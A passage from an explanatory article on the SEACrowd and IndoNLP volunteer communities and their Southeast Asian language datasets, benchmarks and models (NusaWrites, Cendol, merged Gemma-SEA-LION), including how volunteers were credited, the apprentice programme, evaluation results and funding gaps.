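Volunteers could also translate test questions, write new questions about local pictures and compose prompts for image generators. SEACrowd reserved authorship of the experimental papers for people who worked on the models and experiments, so none of these open tasks earned it. Volunteers with 300 points would instead be authors of a separate paper summarising the community's projects in 2025. Separating people who gathered data from those responsible for the experiments partly answers the objection to NusaCrowd's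 author list.

The drawback is that volunteers may get credit later and in a less prominent place. SEACrowd planned to publish the project paper on its website and as a preprint in February 2026, and to send the experimental papers to the field's main conference. Its Hugging Face page has the experimental paper but not the project paper, which may have appeared elsewhere. SIGSEA's constitution also calls for annotators to be compensated fairly for their time and expertise, but it does not specify whether points and a T-shirt are enough.

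### The models released in 2026

In April 2026, Cahyawijaya and colleagues released the second phase's models, training data and tests. They wanted to make general models better at Southeast Asian subjects without making them worse at everything else. Their method has two steps. First, they train a copy of a general model on regional data. Then they average the parameters of the copy and the original:

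merged model = β × regional model + (1 − β) × original model

Here β is the regional model's share. At β = 0.1, the merged model is one-tenth regional and nine-tenths original. The team tried this on an image generator, a model for matching pictures with text, and Gemma 3, Google's 27-billion-parameter vision-language model. These are the average scores for Gemma 3 on tests of image understanding, where higher is better:

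| Version of Gemma 3 | Global tests | Southeast Asian tests | SEA-VQA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.5 | 56.3 | 41.0 |
| Merged, 10% regional | 64.4 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| Regional copy, not merged | 42.1 | 42.2 | 41.9 |

Training on regional data alone made the model much worse, but merging more than reversed the decline. Almost all of the regional improvement came from SEA-VQA, one of three tests in the average. On the other two, the merged model scored 69.5 and 60.2, up from 67.8 and 60.1. Pictures from SEA-VQA had also served as references for choosing SEA-VL's web images, which the team then used for training. The model may therefore have trained on pictures unusually similar to those in the test, although the researchers kept the test questions separate.

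Native speakers found a smaller improvement. On a three-point scale, their average score for Southeast Asian languages rose from 2.09 for the original model to 2.22 for the merged one. Vietnamese, Filipino, Malay and Thai improved, but Indonesian fell from 2.15 to 2.07. The merged model kept about 95% of the global score, which fell from 2.54 to 2.42. Cahyawijaya and colleagues claimed in their summary that the method retained more than 98% of global performance, which is true of the automatic tests of Gemma 3 but not of these ratings.

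After merging, the image generator improved slightly, with judges scoring the cultural correctness of its pictures at 1.57 out of 3, up from 1.49. Adding more regional data did not always help. Gemma's performance fell by about 42% when the team added a dataset of questions about regional food to its training, perhaps because the material was too narrow.

SEACrowd's Hugging Face page groups the paper with three models, including Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-VL, part of AI Singapore's SEA-LION family of language models. Featherless, which hosts the model, credits SEACrowd and AI Singapore jointly on its page *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-VL* and says the model was trained on about 540,000 pairs of instructions and images in 11 languages.

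### Training new researchers

The SEACrowd Apprentice Program, which began as a pilot in August 2024, gave each team a research project to carry from first idea to paper, instead of small, separate tasks. Experienced researchers mentored the teams online. Cahyawijaya, a lead mentor, wrote in his retrospective that many talented people in the region saw no clear route into research and could not get regular advice from someone who knew both the technology and the local context.

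The first batch had three teams and 12 apprentices. One team developed a way to adjust a language model's internal calculations during text generation to stop it from switching to English or another unwanted language. Another trained each of its models on a single language and measured the model's uncertainty when predicting text in other languages. Low uncertainty suggests that two languages have similar structures, so the team could use the results to map relationships between languages. The third built SEADialogues, a collection of conversations about local topics, in eight languages from six countries. Cahyawijaya mentored the first two teams and co-wrote their papers.

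SEACrowd later wrote that all three teams had published at a 2025 workshop on multilingual models, but its own publication list shows two workshop papers and a preprint, which matches Cahyawijaya's account. An apprentice was first author of each of the three papers. This is a good result for three small teams, although not all the apprentices were beginners. At least four had already co-authored SEACrowd's 2024 paper, one of them as a major contributor. The pilot thus brought in newcomers and also gave some existing volunteers a way to progress.

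Cahyawijaya was frank about what went wrong. Apprentices had jobs or studies and struggled to keep up the work for months. Skills varied so much that one or two people in a team could end up with most of the technical work and burn out, while others felt they were slowing the team down and lost interest. Mentors were busy volunteers in different time zones, and mentors on the same team did not always give consistent guidance. Projects had no fixed end date because each was to finish when its paper was ready, and teams lost momentum in the middle, especially after early experiments failed.

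For 2026, the organisers checked applicants' coding experience and available time more carefully. They planned for each team to have lead apprentices, who would share out tasks, and at least one primary and one secondary mentor, so that work could continue if one mentor became too busy. They also limited projects to four months, with presentations at the midpoint and an assessment by people outside the team at the end. These changes address the problems Cahyawijaya described, but he did not say how many apprentices dropped out or how much time the mentors spent, so any improvement is difficult to measure. He judged the first batch worthwhile, but he was an organiser recruiting for the second, so his view may not be impartial.

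The 2026 programme ran from February to June and offered five projects, including work on making language models cheaper to use and on small vision-language models for phones and similar devices. Cahyawijaya was one of six primary mentors. In its latest update on the batch, SEACrowd reported that five teams with 21 apprentices had passed the midpoint and that it was looking for mentors for 2027. It had not yet announced any finished papers.

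## What the work changed in regional language technology

The evidence that the IndoNLP community changed regional language technology is strongest for data, because the group paid for new text in languages that had almost none. The evidence is much weaker for well-known regional models such as SEA-LION and Sailor2, whose builders relied mainly on web text.

### Text written by native speakers

Researchers usually collected local-language text by copying web pages or translating sentences. *NusaWrites* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2023) compared both methods with a third, in which native speakers wrote original paragraphs.

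Speakers of 11 languages produced the translated collection's 72,444 sentences from a pool of 9,449 Indonesian tweets and hotel reviews. For the original collection, speakers wrote 57,409 paragraphs of at least 100 words in ten languages, on set topics such as food, sport and religion. The team searched the web for copied passages and sent back paragraphs that were too alike. It paid the writers above the minimum wage, partly with money from Kaskus, an Indonesian online forum. The two collections cover 12 languages, five of which (Ambon, Bima, Makassarese, Musi and Rejang) previously had no public text collection.

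The team then compared the new text with Wikipedia in Buginese, Javanese, Madurese, Minangkabau and Sundanese. It first measured variety of vocabulary, for example by calculating the share of different words in every run of 20. Cahyawijaya and colleagues wrote that the original paragraphs had more varied vocabulary, but the results are mixed. Wikipedia scored slightly higher in Minangkabau, and translation scored slightly higher in Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. Original writing scored clearly higher only in Buginese, where much of Wikipedia consists of short, repetitive articles. The team found only one suitable person willing to translate into Buginese, so its 1,000 Buginese paragraphs may also come from very few writers.

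The second measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text more accurately. Small models trained on either new collection did much better than those trained on Wikipedia. However, the test sentences came from NusaX's translated reviews and comments, which put the Wikipedia models at a disadvantage.

English loan words made up about 0.1% of the original paragraphs and 1% of the translations, but 5% to 15% of Wikipedia in Minangkabau, Sundanese and Buginese. The team took this as evidence that the paragraphs were closer to local culture. The paragraphs did contain more everyday local words, such as *angkot* (a shared minibus), but they had few loan words partly because the writers were told to use only the local language except for names.

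The new text was also a difficult test. Logistic regression, which had also done well on NusaX, scored 78.23 at identifying the emotion in a paragraph. The best pretrained model that the team adapted to the task scored 67.42, and the best model working from instructions alone scored 21.97. In translation between Indonesian and the local languages, copying the original sentence unchanged scored 23.49 BLEU, while no model working from instructions alone exceeded 6.33. Adapted models had the best average on three of the five classification tasks, so Cahyawijaya and colleagues went too far in concluding that pretrained models could not beat simpler methods.

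*NusaDialogue* (2025) later extended this kind of collection to conversations and their summaries, in Minangkabau, Balinese and Buginese.

### Cendol

In *Cendol* (2024), Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues used the pooled data to build a series of language models for Indonesia. They started from mT5 and LLaMA-2, general models made by Google and Meta, and trained them on requests paired with suitable answers, a method called instruction tuning.

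The team prepared 53.5 million examples, about 41 million of them from 124 parts of NusaCrowd's collection. They made these by inserting existing entries into 10 to 20 phrasings of each type of task, so the same review could appear many times and the 41 million examples contain far fewer original texts. Another 6.3 million came from Wikipedias in local languages and the paragraphs written for NusaWrites. Most of the rest came from Indonesian Wikipedia, the instruction site WikiHow and a machine-translated English dataset.

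The best Cendol model had 3.7 billion parameters and scored about 20% higher on language understanding than other models of similar size. Versions with 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters also outscored models with 7 billion and 13 billion. This is good evidence that NusaCrowd's data was useful for training, at least for the kinds of task it contained. On tasks left out of training, scores fell by 20 to 30 points. The team attributed about 10 points of this drop to harder tasks and the rest to Cendol's difficulty applying what it had learned to new tasks.

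Cendol was weak on local knowledge. On IndoMMLU, a set of Indonesian school and university-entrance questions, its best version scored 23.54, against 39.85 for the largest mT0, a multilingual model. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 34.98 before Cendol's training and 21.87 after it, so the training appears to have made it worse at these questions. Cendol scored highest at interpreting figures of speech in Javanese (55.80) and Sundanese (55.46), but each question had only two possible answers, and mT0 was less than a point behind.

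The researchers tested LoRA, which needs less computing power than full training because it trains only a small addition to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. A 13-billion-parameter Cendol model trained this way scored 47.47 on language understanding, well below the 59.77 of their fully trained 3.7-billion-parameter model. The result was useful to universities with few GPUs because it showed that fully training a smaller model was the better way to adapt one to Indonesian languages.

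### Use by other model builders

The clearest case of reuse is *Lius* (2026), a translation model for Kupang Malay, which is spoken in western Timor. It builds on three versions of Cendol with between 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Its developers mixed 1,000 examples from Cendol's training collection with their own data to preserve the model's earlier abilities. They were short of computing power and storage, so the small versions were still useful two years after Cendol's release.

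Citations are weaker evidence, because they show that people in the field knew of the work but not that they used its data. *Komodo* (2024), which presents a model for Indonesia's regional languages, cites IndoNLU and NusaX. *LoraxBench* (2025), a benchmark for 20 Indonesian languages, cites NusaCrowd, NusaWrites and Cendol.

SEA-LION's link to this work depends on the version. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, describe training version 3 on 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They name neither NusaCrowd nor SEACrowd among their main sources, which were web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and AI Singapore's own collections. Their instruction data included other open datasets, so indirect use is possible. The 2026 SEA-LION image model is directly linked, because SEACrowd shares the credit for it.

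Ng and colleagues chose SEA-HELM over SEACrowd's benchmark because they considered it a better test of regional culture and knowledge. AI Singapore had developed SEA-HELM, so this was not a neutral judgement. At least five of the SEA-LION authors had also co-written SEACrowd's 2024 paper.

*Sailor2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists two major contributors to SEACrowd, Fajri Koto and Zheng-Xin Yong, among its authors. This overlap does not establish that the two projects shared data. In a presentation on the model, Dou said that the Sailor2 team had extracted its Southeast Asian text from 92 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and estimated that this could yield up to 800 billion good-quality tokens.

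SeaLLM came from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *SeaLLMs*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the vocabulary of existing English-centred models and trained them further on regional languages. They released the work in December 2023, one month after SEACrowd opened to volunteers, so the first version could not have used SEACrowd's finished collection. NusaCrowd's data was already available, but there is no documented link between it and SeaLLM. The one clear connection is that SEACrowd's researchers used test questions from the SeaLLM project.

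### What SEACrowd's tests found in 2024

SEACrowd's benchmark covered 13 tasks and 36 indigenous languages according to the paper's summary, or 38 according to its introduction. Lovenia and colleagues tested language, speech and image models without giving them examples of the tasks. Aya-101, an open model for 101 languages, did best at language understanding, ahead of GPT-4. Among the speech models, Whisper was strong in national languages such as Thai and Indonesian but less accurate in smaller ones. The image-captioning test had data for only four languages, all national.

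Average scores can hide large differences between languages, so the team also calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for unequal incomes. Zero means equal scores in every language, and higher values mean larger gaps. In its general weighted form, the calculation is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ 2m

Here x is the score in a language, w is that language's share of the total weight, and m is the weighted average score. Two equally weighted languages with scores of 80 and 40 give a coefficient of 0.17. If both scored 20, the coefficient would be zero, so a model that performs equally badly in every language can still look fair. Lovenia and colleagues chose a weighting halfway between equal weights and weights proportional to the number of speakers.

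The table compares seven of the 18 language models. Its last column gives the share of answers that a separate program judged natural.

| Model | Intended coverage | Gini coefficient | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-101 | 101 languages | 0.095 | 8% |
| SeaLLM v2.5 | Southeast Asia | 0.116 | 27% |
| mT0 | About 100 languages | 0.131 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | General use | 0.155 | 17% |
| SEA-LION | Southeast Asia | 0.204 | 59% |
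| Cendol-LLaMA2 | Indonesia | 0.267 | 37% |
| Cendol-mT5 | Indonesia | 0.378 | 24% |

Cendol-mT5 had the most unequal scores across languages of all 18 models. Its developers had trained it to follow instructions in Indonesian and related languages, but SEACrowd also tested it in languages such as Thai, Khmer and Vietnamese. Good scores in the first group and poor scores in the second produce a high coefficient. The comparison with mT0 supports this explanation, because both models started from mT5 but mT0's instruction training covered many more languages. The result is a reason not to use Cendol across the region, but it provides little evidence about how well Cendol serves Indonesians.

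To judge how natural the models' answers sounded in nine languages, including English, the team trained a program to tell ordinary writing from "translationese", text that reads like a translation. Even the best model, SEA-LION, sounded natural less than 60% of the time. Aya-101 was the most equal across languages but came last, so a model can evidently handle many languages fairly evenly and still write stiffly in all of them.

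The exact percentages are less reliable, because the program was right only 79% of the time on its own test. It also classified only 9% of the English answers as natural, the lowest figure for any language, although such models are usually strongest in English. Its examples of natural English reflected Southeast Asian usage, so it may have been detecting a lack of local style as well as signs of translation.

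### Newer models

Those results are now dated because developers have replaced most of the models. *SEA-HELM* (2025) still found significant performance gaps between English and Southeast Asian languages, including official languages with millions of speakers. It also found that regional training brought models with 7 to 9 billion parameters much closer to far larger ones such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

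Regional training modestly improved performance in Indonesian. Ng and colleagues reported that the Gemma version of SEA-LION v3 scored 66.26 on core language tasks, against 64.04 for Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2. SEA-LION was better at following instructions (94.29 against 88.57) but worse in longer conversations (65.85 against 68.78). They also reported a 14-point rise in the overall average, from 55.33 to 69.35, but no category in their table rose by more than 10.5 points, so at least one of the averages is probably wrong.

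By 2026, Cendol was no longer an obvious choice for comparisons of Indonesian models. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026), a test of value judgements based on Indonesia's state philosophy, included SEA-LION versions 3 and 4, SeaLLMs v3 and the Indonesian model Sahabat-AI, but not Cendol. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), developers of the main Southeast Asian models all started from multilingual models with public weights and trained them further on regional text. Cendol's developers had also started from existing models, but relied on instruction data, much of it made from small labelled datasets.

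### Recognition from institutions

The most detailed outside account of the field is a study completed around the end of 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. It counted 35 language models for Southeast Asia released between 2020 and 2024. It described the benchmarks and data collections of 2020 to 2022, the period of IndoNLU, IndoNLG and NusaX, as a step towards more ambitious projects. It also recommended the "open, collaborative approach" of the region's technical researchers, though not of SEACrowd specifically, as a model for partnerships with historians, anthropologists and others.

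The Carnegie study cited the group's *One Country, 700+ Languages* on the difficulties of collecting data, and its Cendol paper on how inefficiently models process languages that their vocabularies represent poorly. Cendol found that a model given a vocabulary based on Indonesian needed 21% fewer tokens for Indonesian text and generated answers about 19% faster. For ChatGPT's early weakness in Sundanese, the study used a 2023 evaluation that Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and Wilie had co-written. In that evaluation, ChatGPT correctly translated none of 30 English sentences into Sundanese and nine of 30 Sundanese sentences into English.

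Indonesia's education ministry and Singapore's National Research Foundation supported Cendol, with the ministry providing part of the computing power. In Thailand, the technology company SCB 10X and the research institute VISTEC share credit with SEACrowd for a public ranking of Thai language models. Ng and colleagues cited that ranking as evidence that existing regional models performed poorly in Thai. VISTEC employed Peerat Limkonchotiwat, a major contributor to SEACrowd, so the partnership grew at least partly from the community's membership.

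### What volunteers could not supply

State and company programmes have far more money. Singapore committed S$70 million (about US$50 million) over two years to regional models in December 2023. In Indonesia, the technology group GoTo and the telecoms company Indosat started Sahabat-AI. According to NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct*, one Sahabat-AI model used about 448,000 instruction-answer pairs in Indonesian, 96,000 in Javanese and 98,000 in Sundanese.

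SEACrowd's catalogue could not close the gap by itself, because listing a dataset adds no new text and some languages have little more than a word list. Even the text IndoNLP commissioned is small by current standards. If each NusaWrites paragraph has the minimum 100 words, the collection contains about 5.7 million words, whereas one regional model described in *OpenSeal* used 400 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Licensing is another obstacle for companies, since only about 53% of SEACrowd's datasets clearly allow commercial use.

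Carnegie argued that a language belongs to a community and recommended settling who owns language data, and who makes decisions about it, before collecting it. SEACrowd leaves rights with each dataset's owner, which protects researchers and institutions but does not necessarily give speakers a say.

This work is still needed despite increased funding. The 400 billion tokens covered 13 languages, but Javanese and Sundanese were the only local languages of Indonesia among them. Anyone building a tool for Rejang would still have to start with something like the 1,200 paragraphs and 1,574 translated sentences in NusaWrites.
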